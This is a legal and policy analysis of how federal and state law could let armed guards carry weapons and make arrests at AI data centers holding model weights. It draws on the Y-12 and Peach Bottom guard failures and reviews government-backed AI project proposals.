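Ostrander might already be able to use the armored-car law, which covers companies that carry currency, bullion, securities, precious metals and "other articles of unusual value". A drive that holds model weights is arguably such an article. Most of its value lies in the information on it, but much the same is true of a stock certificate. If Ostrander hired an armored-car company to take the drive from West Texas to Santa Clara, the Texas crew could probably stay armed the whole way.

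Ostrander could not get the same result by putting its own guards in a van, because the act applies only to companies that have registered as interstate carriers and are in the business of moving valuables. It also could not keep the armored-car crew on as guards in Santa Clara, because the act covers people who protect goods that an armored-car company transports, and the transport ends once the drive is in a server rack.

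Congress could remove these limits by writing a similar law for guards at covered sites. A guard who mainly worked in West Texas could then carry a Texas-licensed weapon in Santa Clara at any time, without the declared emergency that the draft clause based on section 161A requires. If the Texas license covered a semi-automatic rifle, the new law would override California's ban on it. It might not override the state's ban on sales of large magazines, because the armored-car law mentions only weapons, so the new law should name magazines and ammunition too.

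Guards who normally work in Santa Clara would gain nothing there, since they would need a California license. A Texas guard with a rifle and a California guard with a pistol could end up at the same door. Ostrander would be tempted to classify everyone as a Texas guard. The rule that guards must be licensed in the state where they mainly work is a safeguard against this, as long as somebody checks the shift records.

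### Commissioning Ostrander's guards

A copy of the railroad law would give Ostrander's guards arrest powers that a copy of the armored-car law would not. Texas would first have to commission them as police, because section 28101 of the railroad law covers only people whom a state has commissioned "as a police officer". Armed guards in Texas hold a "security officer commission", which carries no police powers. The drafter would need to keep the words "as a police officer", or thousands of ordinary Texas guards could claim to be police.

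Texas does not appear to have a category of police commission that would cover an AI company's guards, so its legislature would probably have to create one. It might be willing to, since Texas already commissions railroad police and special rangers who investigate livestock theft for a cattle raisers' association.

After commissioning an officer in Texas, Ostrander would send its letter to California. The officer could then serve in Santa Clara if the bill covered leased sites. Section 28101 applies where a railroad "owns property", and Ostrander rents its Santa Clara building, although it may own the servers there. Wording the bill as "owns or leases" would prevent a dispute over whether owning the servers is enough.

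The Texas officer's powers in Santa Clara would depend on whether the bill followed section 28101 or Part 207. If it gave visiting officers the powers of a California police officer, the officer could arrest the engineer on reasonable grounds to suspect a felony, as DOE's guards can, and could also follow the engineer into the street. If it gave them only the powers of a California AI-company officer, and California had never created that job, the officer would have no more power than a private person.

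The rules on deadly force would change little, because California does not allow police to shoot a fleeing thief who threatens nobody. The rules on guns would not change much either, because Section 28101 does not mention guns, and California's exemptions from its assault weapons ban name particular public agencies, which would not include Ostrander.

The power to lend officers suits railroads better than AI companies, though it looks useful in an emergency. A railroad has little to fear from another railroad's officer in its yard. Ostrander's competitors would very much like to see its servers, so Ostrander might prefer to wait for the county sheriff rather than let their officers in.

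### Reciprocity or preemption

The table assumes that Congress has adapted each law for AI sites and that Texas has cooperated.

| | Railroad method | Armored-car method | Firearms preemption, as in section 161A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the guards' authority | A Texas police commission | A Texas weapon license | Approval by a federal agency |
| Arrests by Texas guards in Santa Clara | Police powers, if the bill grants them or California has an equivalent officer | Citizen's arrest only | Citizen's arrest only |
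| Rifles that California bans | No | Yes, if the Texas license covers them | Yes, if the agency approves them |
| Guards who normally work in Santa Clara | Need a commission from California, or from another state where they live | Need a California license | Can have the same rifles as visiting guards |

Preemption is a better way to arm the guards than the armored-car method. Under preemption, a federal official can consider the Santa Clara building's other tenants before deciding whether to allow rifles there. Under the armored-car method, Texas would in effect make that decision by licensing the rifle, although people in California would bear the risk of a stray bullet. California legislators would have reason to resent this more than a federal override, because California's members of Congress can vote on a federal law, while no one in Texas answers to California voters.

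The railroad method has more advantages for arrests. State police academies, licensing boards and prosecutors already exist, and a federal agency would need years to build equivalents. The officers would also enforce state law, so Congress could write a shorter list of crimes than the one for DOE's guards.

A state can refuse to issue commissions, however. Wyoming's legislators were still defeating railroad police bills in 2013, so the railroads there had to ask individual counties to appoint reserve deputies. Congress could not order Texas to commission Ostrander's guards, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not command state officers to run a federal program, in that case background checks on gun buyers. Congress could let a federal official commission the guards when a state would not, but federal law would then need to define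 their powers, much as section 161k does.

A state could also withdraw its consent later. If Texas copied Minnesota's rule, a licensing board could immediately leave Ostrander without police, even though the weights would still need guarding. The board needs that power, because a state that cannot shut down a bad company force will end up with something like the Coal and Iron Police. A federal statute could preserve that power and keep the weights guarded by requiring the company to have a written agreement with the sheriff or state police, whose officers would take over the same day at the company's expense.

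## Guard failures at Y-12 and Peach Bottom, and what they show about training and oversight

The statutes that let guards carry guns and make arrests mostly leave training and inspection to the agency in charge. Two security failures suggest how an AI statute should cover them. In July 2012, three peace activists reached the building where the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee stores its uranium. In 2007, a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty.

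### Before dawn at Y-12

Y-12 makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. In 2012 the contractor B&W ran the plant for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of nuclear weapons, and WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

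Early on July 28, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli, came over the ridge north of the plant. They walked about 600 meters from the boundary to three fences fitted with sensors and cut through each with bolt cutters, according to a federal agent's affidavit reported in *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms* (Huotari, 2012).

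Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, an excerpt from a book by the reporter Dan Zak, gives the best clock times. The three intruders were at the second fence at about 4:15. By 4:29 they were through the third and 75 feet from the uranium building. They painted slogans, poured blood on the walls and hammered chips off a guard tower. A patrol vehicle approached at 4:35. The Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities* puts their wait at the building at about 15 minutes, compared with six minutes in Zak's account.

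The alarms worked, but nobody promptly sent a patrol to look. B&W's own report said the sequence of alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed", according to the Times Free Press. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that a guard inside the building checked the fences with a movable camera, against policy, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. A fixed camera covering the break-in point had been out of service for about six months.

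Kirk Garland, the first guard to arrive, had 30 years' experience. The inspector general found that Garland stayed in the vehicle to answer a call, noticed the three intruders only when they walked up to surrender, and then let them fetch things from their backpacks. But Garland told Oak Ridge Today that he recognized them as protesters, called for backup and gave orders that they obeyed during the three to five minutes he was alone with them. He saw no reason to draw a gun, and he had received no training at Y-12 in handling demonstrators.

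WSI fired Garland. He probably should have kept his distance and protected his weapon, since the backpacks could have held explosives. But he was right not to shoot. A supervisor who punishes a guard in this position should make clear that the punishment is for failing to take those precautions, or the next guard may draw too soon.

### Powers the guards already had

The guards could arrest the three for trespass and for damaging the fences. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Walli* (2015) mentions several "lethal force" zones on their route, but even in those zones DOE's rule allows deadly force only when it is necessary. It was not necessary against three people offering a guard bread. Necessity would have been harder to judge a few minutes earlier, when a guard might have seen only figures in the dark cutting their way toward a uranium vault. Y-12 also had armored cars with Gatling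 guns. More firepower or wider legal powers would have made no difference, because the guards didn't use the means they already had to find out who was at the fence.

If Congress wants a serious penalty for cutting into the inner area of an AI site, it should write that offense and not rely on sabotage law. When the three Y-12 intruders refused to plead guilty, the government dropped the misdemeanor trespass charge and charged them with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions because the three had not intended to interfere with the national defense. Their convictions for about $8,000 of property damage stood.

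### Inspections that found Y-12 excellent

NNSA's site office had sent headquarters favorable quarterly reports on Y-12's security, and senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites. The reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. DOE's independent oversight office had also found in May 2012 that the site's systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but it had reviewed only the alarms.

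Representative Loretta Sanchez said at a House Armed Services Committee hearing (*Y-12 Intrusion*, 2013) that B&W drafted its own annual evaluation, which NNSA officials then reviewed. The evaluation rated B&W's security work "excellent" and contributed to a $51 million incentive fee for 2011. Investigators from a watchdog group wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Security at Y-12 nun too good*, 2012) that nobody had staged a full mock attack at the site since 2009.

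Federal officials received a list of the broken equipment every day. They told the inspector general that under NNSA's contractor governance system they could no longer intervene if the contractor had recorded each fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who led a task force on the failure, found the same problem well beyond Y-12. The task force called the policy "eyes on, hands off", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

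The split between the two contractors made this worse because B&W maintained the cameras, while WSI's guards depended on them and often learned that one was broken only when they tried to use it. DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Pantex classed its cameras as critical, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower class, so repairs could wait.

Ostrander has a similar split. It runs its own cameras in Texas, and a security firm employs the guards. In Santa Clara the landlord may control the cameras in the lobby and loading dock, which would add a third party.

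After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras within a day and began repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. NNSA placed the guards under the plant operator's contract. Six leaders at the operator and the guard contractor retired or lost their posts there, and five members of the guard force were fired, demoted or suspended. DOE later replaced both companies.

### The test in the patrol car

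A month after the break-in, DOE's independent oversight office came to inspect the guards. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, an inspector riding in a patrol vehicle found a copy of the written test that guards were to take the next day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there.

The oversight office had emailed the test, with answers, to B&W and to NNSA's local office to check for accuracy. B&W sent it to a WSI manager, who passed it to two officers. One of them mentioned it at a daily meeting and emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid, warning in the email that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. Captains and lieutenants then passed the test to the guards.

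WSI's staff all denied any intent to cheat. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but doubted their denials, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. It also blamed the arrangement that gave the contractors the test. Federal officials at many sites knew too little about guarding to check the questions, so the oversight office relied on the companies it was testing. NNSA disagreed and blamed a contractor official's abuse of trust. Both explanations can be true, but only the inspector general's suggests a lasting remedy, which is to employ federal staff who can write and check a test themselves.

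In 2004 the inspector general found that two Oak Ridge guards had seen computer simulations of four mock attacks before the exercise. The inspector general also heard of similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. According to the Center for Public Integrity, guards had also disabled the laser gear that registers a "kill". A 2005 inspection found that guards spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned, signed rosters for training they had not received, and routinely worked more than 60 hours a week, the maximum DOE considered safe.

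### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Exelon ran the Peach Bottom power plant in 2007, and Wackenhut, the company that WSI-Oak Ridge came from, supplied its guards. The guards worked 12-hour shifts, and those not on patrol or at a post waited in a "ready room" to respond to any attack.

In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the NRC that guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The NRC referred the complaint to Exelon, which reported that it could not substantiate it, and the NRC closed the case in August. Meanwhile Kerry Beal, a guard at the plant, was filming colleagues asleep in the ready room. A New York television station told the NRC about the videos in September, and the agency sent a special inspection team. The team confirmed that guards had been inattentive on March 12, June 9, June 20 and August 10. The June incidents came after the manager's letter and before the NRC closed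 the case.

These guards were armed, and like other licensee guards they depended on state law for any power to detain or shoot someone, but this did not affect whether they stayed awake on duty.

The NRC concluded that the sleeping had not significantly degraded the plant's security, since other guards remained at their posts. This finding is only partly reassuring, because the people in the ready room were the reserve the plant would have relied on in an attack. Exelon dropped Wackenhut and employed the guards itself. The NRC asked every nuclear power plant how it kept guards attentive, proposed a $65,000 fine for Exelon, and tightened its procedure for referring complaints to the companies concerned.

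The NRC's routine inspections had not exposed the problem. Guards will stay awake in the ready room when they expect an inspector, so an AI statute should protect guards who report misconduct at other times.

### Hours, scores and fitness

DOE sets fitness, medical and training standards for its contractor guards in 10 CFR Part 1046. The NRC sets its standards for power plant guards in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 73, and separate rules cover working hours and drug testing. The table gives the main requirements without the changes the NRC proposed in 2026.

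| | DOE's contractor guards | Guards at nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Yearly test. Basic standard: half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds, and 40 yards from a prone start in 8.5 seconds. Advanced standard: a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds, and 40 yards in 8 seconds | Yearly test that each plant designs around the guards' duties |
| Shooting | Requalify every six months, on courses that DOE approves | Requalify every year, by day and night: 70 percent with handguns and shotguns, 80 percent with rifles, and 80 percent on a tactical course |
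| Knowledge and drills | Refresher training every year | 80 percent on written exams, a tactical drill every quarter and a mock attack every year |
| Hours | 60 a week as the safe limit, in the 2005 inspection | At most 16 in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days |
| Vetting | Federal security clearance, plus yearly reliability reviews for those with access to the most dangerous material | Background investigation, psychological assessment and random drug tests, besides the firearms check |

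Some DOE guards at fixed posts take an easier physical test than the runs in the table. An AI statute could adopt the shooting standards almost unchanged, but the runs suit a large campus better than Ostrander's leased building, where a guard mostly has to search bags and stop people at a door. The NRC matches the fitness test to the job, which works better for a building like that, provided somebody outside the company approves the test.

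Neither set of standards would have prevented these failures. A guard who can run a mile in eight minutes may still ignore an alarm that has been false a hundred times before. The Oak Ridge rosters also show that a training requirement does little unless someone checks that the training took place.

### Mock attacks

In a force-on-force exercise, a team with simulated weapons attacks a site while its guards try to stop the attack. Section 2210d of title 42, which Congress enacted in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate security at least every three years at the classes of licensed sites it selects. The evaluations must include exercises that simulate the threat the site is supposed to withstand. The NRC must also limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results, make sure companies correct serious defects, and report to Congress every year.

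Outside testers showed their value at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. In 2008 the laboratory passed its own security review, and NNSA's managers at the site passed it too. DOE's independent office then tested the guards and gave them its lowest rating, according to the chairman's statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

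In April 2026 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which the plants will lead them and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says its resident inspectors will still watch daily security operations and its regional inspectors will examine samples of training and equipment maintenance. But under section 2210d the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, and a critic could argue that watching a company test itself falls short of conducting an evaluation. A drafter who wants federal employees to plan and lead the mock attacks should state that in the statute.

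The rules on guards may also loosen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published on June 26, is meant to reduce regulatory burden while keeping sites adequately protected. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, the rule would replace some detailed requirements, including ones on training, with goals that each company must meet. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it would also allow remote fitness assessments and base fatigue management on risk. The commission issued draft guides on guard training and fatigue the same week.

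DOE has gone further for a group of experimental reactors that private companies are building. It rewrote its internal orders for them without public comment, which the law requires for regulations but not for orders, according to OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). VKTR reports that DOE cut seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, to one 23-page order. The cuts removed detailed firearms training standards, limits on guards' hours and the requirement to issue body armor. In a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) objects that the new standards are vague and hard to enforce, and that they leave much to the companies. DOE says it shared early versions with the companies to speed up its reviews while maintaining safety and security,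 according to Michigan Public (2026).

These orders cover the new reactors, not Y-12 or Pantex, and shorter rules are not always worse. Y-12 had plenty of rules when its guards failed in 2012. But at the 2013 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette described a cycle in which an incident brings a crackdown, laboratories complain about paperwork, the rules are relaxed and another incident follows. An AI statute could help prevent this by putting the most important minimums in the law itself, where an agency cannot quietly remove them.

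### Who could inspect AI sites

No federal agency now has the job of inspecting guards at private AI sites. Five could plausibly take it on, and each would need new authority from Congress.

| Agency | Useful experience | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's independent assessment office | Tests armed guards with mock attacks | Authority over private AI companies, and some independence if DOE is also their customer |
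| NRC | Inspects private companies' guards | Authority outside nuclear licensing, and a continuing program of leading mock attacks |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Inspects private companies that hold classified information | Authority over unclassified weights, and experience of testing armed response |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Inspected high-risk chemical plants until its legal authority expired in July 2023 | Power to compel AI companies to meet security standards, and experience with guards' arrest powers |
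| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests AI models | Regulatory powers, and staff who know how to guard a building |

DOE's office looks like the best starting point because staging safe mock attacks on a guard force and judging the results is the hardest skill to build from nothing. The office exposed Livermore's weakness and found the leaked test, but it had also emailed that test to the contractors. Congress could have the office supply the mock attackers and a new, separate inspectorate decide whether a site passed. The inspectorate could borrow technical staff from the Commerce Department to judge where the weights are and which doors matter.

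Nuclear exercises mainly test whether guards can stop an armed team. Inspectors of AI sites should also test for insider theft by having someone try to walk out with a dummy drive. This costs little, and they could do it often.

### A draft oversight clause

The clause below would accompany the earlier one on firearms. "The Inspectorate" is an independent federal office whose head serves a fixed term.

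1. **Training.** Before armed duty, a guard must complete a course on legal powers, force, searches, alarms and demonstrators. The guard must score at least 80 percent on a written test and with each assigned weapon, by day and night. Guards requalify with weapons every six months, and on fitness and knowledge every year. The Secretary may raise these minimums by regulation but not lower them.
2. **Vetting and hours.** Guards must pass a background investigation and a psychological assessment before armed duty, with random drug tests and a yearly review afterward. They may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 or 72 in any seven days.
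3. **Equipment.** The company must name one officer who answers for the guards, cameras, alarms and locks together. Repairs to a failed camera or alarm must begin within 24 hours, and a guard must watch the affected area until it works. The company must report any failure that lasts more than seven days.
4. **Inspection.** The Inspectorate may enter a covered site at any hour without notice and may order the company to correct a defect. It may not rely solely on the company's assessment of itself. Its staff may not hold a financial interest in the company or its guard contractor.
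5. **Tests.** Federal employees must plan and lead a mock armed attack at least every three years, and an unannounced attempt to remove a dummy drive at least twice a year. Nobody who works for the company or its guard contractor may see test material in advance, except a safety officer who takes no part in the test.
6. **Complaints.** The Inspectorate must investigate complaints about guards itself. The company and its contractors may not punish anyone for making one in good faith.
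7. **Shootings and arrests.** The company must report any shot fired outside training within one hour, and any arrest within 24 hours, and must preserve all recordings. The Inspectorate must publish yearly totals and a summary of each shooting.
8. **Withdrawal from a guard.** A guard who fires at someone, or who fails the same test twice, loses federal authority to carry a gun and make arrests until the Inspectorate restores it.
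9. **Withdrawal from a site.** The Inspectorate may suspend a site's authority at once if its guards endanger the public or cannot protect the weights. The sheriff or state police then take over under a prior agreement, at the company's expense. The company may appeal, but the suspension continues in the meantime.

In Santa Clara, the third paragraph would force Ostrander to renegotiate its lease, because its named officer cannot be held responsible for a lobby camera that only the landlord may repair. The mock attack would also need care, because the other tenants have not agreed to have people with imitation rifles in their lobby, and one of them would call the police. The Inspectorate could hold the exercise on a Sunday night, warn the police shortly beforehand and keep a safety officer at the shared entrance.

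The dummy-drive test would be simpler. An inspector with an ordinary employee badge would put the drive in a coat pocket and leave at the end of a shift. If the guard let the inspector leave with it, Ostrander would have to correct its searches, and the Inspectorate could return unannounced the following week.

Paragraph eight would sometimes leave Ostrander short of guards. If three guards fired their weapons during a real attack, all three would lose their federal authority that night, even if they had acted well. The company would have to keep a few trained people in reserve or ask the police to cover the gap. It could not keep the remaining guards on for a 20-hour shift instead.

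## What proposals for government-backed AI projects say about guards

Since 2024, researchers, the White House and a commission that advises Congress have called for projects in which the federal government would help build, own or protect the sites where frontier models run. Such a project could avoid some of the legal work that a private site needs, because Congress has already given powers to guards at several kinds of federal property.

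A plan for guards has to cover who they are, what weapons they carry, whether they may make arrests, when they may shoot and which law gives them those powers. The proposals describe computers, networks and staff vetting in detail, but even the most specific ones on guards name an agency or call for armed guards without settling the other questions.

### A site guarded by the Defense Department

In 2025, Nevo proposed a plan for reaching security level 5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states. The government would own the data centers, and private partners would help run them, as they do at DOE's national laboratories. The work would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites and end with full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department would be responsible for physical security and the intelligence agencies for counterintelligence.

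The plan does not cover weapons, arrests or deadly force. It asks the Commerce Department's AI center, the Defense Department and DOE to include "legal authorities" in the feasibility study. Those authorities could include guards' powers, but Nevo does not draft any such powers or mention guards there.

The choice of the Defense Department affects what powers the guards would have. Under 10 U.S.C. 2672, the Secretary of Defense may designate military or civilian personnel to protect the department's property, carry guns and make arrests for federal offenses. The section does not extend these powers to contractors. 10 U.S.C. 2465 generally bars the department from hiring contractors as guards at its installations, but it exempts government-owned sites that private companies operate, the kind of site Nevo wants. The department could therefore hire contractor guards there who lacked the arrest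 powers of contractor guards at Pantex.

Nevo would also let either department lead the construction. If DOE owned the site and the Defense Department guarded it, neither department's statute would clearly apply. Section 161k covers DOE's own employees and contractors, while section 2672 covers property under the Defense Department's control. The two departments could probably solve this with an agreement on custody of the site.

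The rules on shooting also differ. DOE's rule allows deadly force to protect nuclear weapons and certain nuclear material. The Defense Department's directive on the use of force, 5210.56, covers a broader category, assets vital to national security, which need not be nuclear. The choice of department might therefore determine whether a guard could shoot someone running away with the weights.

Nevo proposes more specific tests, in which the National Security Agency, U.S. Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using hacking, physical intrusion and real employee credentials. Federal law requires mock attacks at nuclear plants only every three years. But these agencies specialize in espionage and hacking, and DOE's inspectors have more experience testing armed guards safely. The CIA would also need a careful legal opinion, because its governing statute denies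 it police powers and internal security functions.

The plan's pilot sites would also serve as "emergency" facilities for models that are found to be dangerous or strategically important only after training. A small pilot site could suddenly hold some of the most valuable weights in the country, so its guards would need their legal powers before the full-scale sites existed.

### What level 5 asks of guards

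RAND's 2024 report on model weights contains the most explicit call for armed guards. Its detailed measures for level 5 include "multiple armed guards" and digital security systems to protect the sensitive areas at all times. At level 4, people and machines must already watch every route to the weights, so that no one person or pair can get in without further approval.

RAND has some reason to want more than one guard. It cites a break-in at a Chicago data facility in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of servers. The break-in was the facility's fourth in two years. The thieves apparently wanted hardware, but people trying to steal model weights could use the same method.

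The measures do not specify what type of gun the guards carry, who employs them or what powers they have. A private company could meet the requirement today with guards licensed by Texas or California. RAND's benchmark therefore supports using armed guards, but does not by itself support a federal statute.

RAND also proposes physical protection, such as security guards, for senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive material. Nevo similarly suggests that some key employees may need special protection. A law that covered only guards at designated sites would not apply to a bodyguard outside an engineer's house, even though much of the recent American violence over AI and data centers has targeted people.

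A newer standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), concentrates on the building. It is a preliminary draft from March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose members include security engineers from frontier AI companies. Everyone would enter and leave the protected rooms through mantraps, which are small spaces between two interlocking doors. Two people with the company's highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

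The physical controls in the draft do not call for armed guards. They mention security guards only in explanatory text copied from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as people who might help operate a mantrap. The draft does set time limits for responding to an alarm, based on the government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Someone must arrive within 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers, or within five minutes if it is not.

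Running servers can hardly be kept in a safe, so the five-minute limit would probably apply to them. At Y-12, a patrol car arrived about 20 minutes after the intruders reached the second fence. The sheriff could not be sure of reaching Ostrander's campus in West Texas within five minutes either. The draft therefore seems to require a response force on site without specifying who would be in it or what they could do when they arrived.

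Mantraps could do some of the guards' work. If Ostrander's engineer tried to leave with the drive, the outer door could stay shut while someone checked, so nobody would have to chase the engineer. Ostrander would still need a legal ground for keeping the engineer inside, because locking someone in can be false imprisonment, just as physically holding them can.

The draft also limits how quickly data can leave the most protected rooms over a network, so larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, which would routinely leave the building. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of a company that trains one model at several sites and might move such media every day. Guards would have to distinguish an authorized courier from a thief, and the courier might need armed protection on the road. An AI statute would need to cover property in transit, as section 161k does.

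RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes level 5 sites that would run trained models for purposes such as national security and emergency response. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND judged level 5 out of reach in 2024 but now considers these sites possible with proven technology. The paper's summary lists "restricted physical access" among the operating constraints but does not mention guards. Guarding such a site would be easier because few people would have a reason to enter.

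### Calls for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The recommendation covered contracts, money and priority for supplies, but not guards.

Military police guarded Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, while companies employed guards at some of the project's factories. Comparing a government-backed AI project to it therefore leaves open whether military police or company guards would protect the AI sites.

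Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, cite the commission's recommendation as a sign of growing support for government involvement. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centers with former special forces operators. They concluded that gaps in physical and computer security would let a competent adversary steal sensitive information and compromise a national project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one attack they describe, with the details redacted, could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year and cost as little as $20,000 to carry out.

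Harris and Harris also ask whether the government should nationalize the leading AI companies or hire them as contractors. The choice is fundamental for guards because existing federal powers depend heavily on who owns the property and who holds the contract.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the essays, calls for data centers cut off from outside networks, with physical security "on par with most secure military bases", including fortifications, extensive surveillance and an "onsite response team". He thought adversaries might eventually send special operations teams, and that only the government could provide enough protection.

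The list of measures has no rules on arrest or force. This is a particular problem for one measure, "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" for research staff, which may refer to leaving the job, the country or the building. If it includes the building, guards need a lawful reason to stop employees from leaving when they have stolen nothing.

Aschenbrenner did not settle on an agency either. In a podcast interview that month, quoted in *Control Plane*, he said that at the very least intelligence agencies "need to run security for these labs". Nevo would give physical security to the Defense Department instead.

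So far the government has not taken over the labs. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found the essays more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. A national project may never come, so a statute for private sites may be needed indefinitely.

### Sites that DOE already guards

President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, also invokes the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build a computing platform for training scientific AI models, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and resources from private partners. The platform must meet security requirements, including classification, supply chain and cybersecurity standards. The order also calls for strict vetting of users but does not mention guards.

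DOE may not need new powers for much of this work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes AI projects under way at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. All three are nuclear weapons laboratories, where section 161k already lets guards carry guns and make arrests.

The President can tell DOE how to use section 161k, but an executive order cannot give a company's guards at a private partner's data center a federal arrest power that Congress has not authorized. The Secretary could ask for that power in the annual report that the White House order requires on any "authorities" the mission needs. The first report was due by November 24, 2026.

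Companies may also build on DOE's land. In July 2025 the department selected four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 DOE sites, mainly on whether they could supply enough power. Pantex and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons, ranked among the highest.

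If Ostrander leased land at Pantex and built its own data center there, government ownership of the land alone would not give the guards it hired powers under section 161k, because they would not work for a DOE contractor.

DOE could instead assign Pantex's existing guards to the building. They could arrest a stranger who climbed the fence, since trespass on a DOE site is on DOE's list of crimes for which they can make arrests. Ostrander's engineer would be harder to arrest because the engineer has permission to be there, Ostrander owns the drive, and the list omits theft of trade secrets. DOE would need to expand the list or, if section 161k is too narrow for that, ask Congress to change the law.

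### What the documents specify

| Document | Guards | Weapons | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's plan | The Defense Department handles physical security | Not specified | A study of "legal authorities" |
| RAND's 2024 measures for level 5 | Several guards at all times, employer not specified | "Armed", with no further detail | Not specified |
| Physical controls by Thiergart and colleagues | Alarm responders, employer not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
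| Aschenbrenner's measures in Situational Awareness | A response team on the site, with government help | Not specified | Not specified |
| Genesis Mission order by the White House | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yearly reports on needed "authorities" |

None of the five proposals covers arrests or deadly force, although some discuss new laws for other purposes. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of "new statutory authority" for vetting employees, and Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law for the same purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress create a board that could block the training of new models.

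NIST's draft guidance of July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, its advice includes encryption, control of users' access, monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes physical separation from other networks. These measures do not help a guard decide whether to detain someone.

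### Why ownership matters

The federal laws that give guards both guns and arrest powers depend on the government having a stake in the site, and it has none in Ostrander's own campus. Section 161A covers private sites, but only nuclear ones, and it does not let guards make arrests.

If the government bought the West Texas campus, the servers and the weights, an agency could guard them under its existing law almost immediately. For example, DOE's contractor guards could arrest someone who stole a drive, because the drive would be federal property.

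If the government only hired Ostrander, the guards' powers would depend on the contract and could differ from one hall to the next.

Soldiers could not easily replace civilian guards, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars using the military to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Soldiers may protect a military base, but posting them at Ostrander's gate to search and arrest its employees would be much harder to justify.

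Government ownership would also protect only the copies moved to the government's site. Ostrander's other copy would stay in the shared building in Santa Clara, which the government is unlikely to buy. Aschenbrenner argued that the sites that run models need the same protection as those that train them, and one remote federal campus probably could not provide it.

In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued that AI companies would find it extremely hard to move their best engineers to the desert. The later draft standard would allow offices in places such as San Francisco to connect to the protected network if they met the same physical requirements. Guards at a San Francisco office would work under California law, even if the weights were on a federal site in Texas.

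### The case for leaving guards out

Leaving guards out of these proposals is defensible because companies can hire guards in months, whereas secure chips and buildings take years. Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to requirements with long lead times because they want companies to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so.

This is a good reason to postpone hiring the guards, but not to postpone the law. The first nuclear plants to use section 161A waited ten years for permission. With a similar delay, a company could finish its secure building and fill every guard post before the guards had the powers that its security plan assumed.

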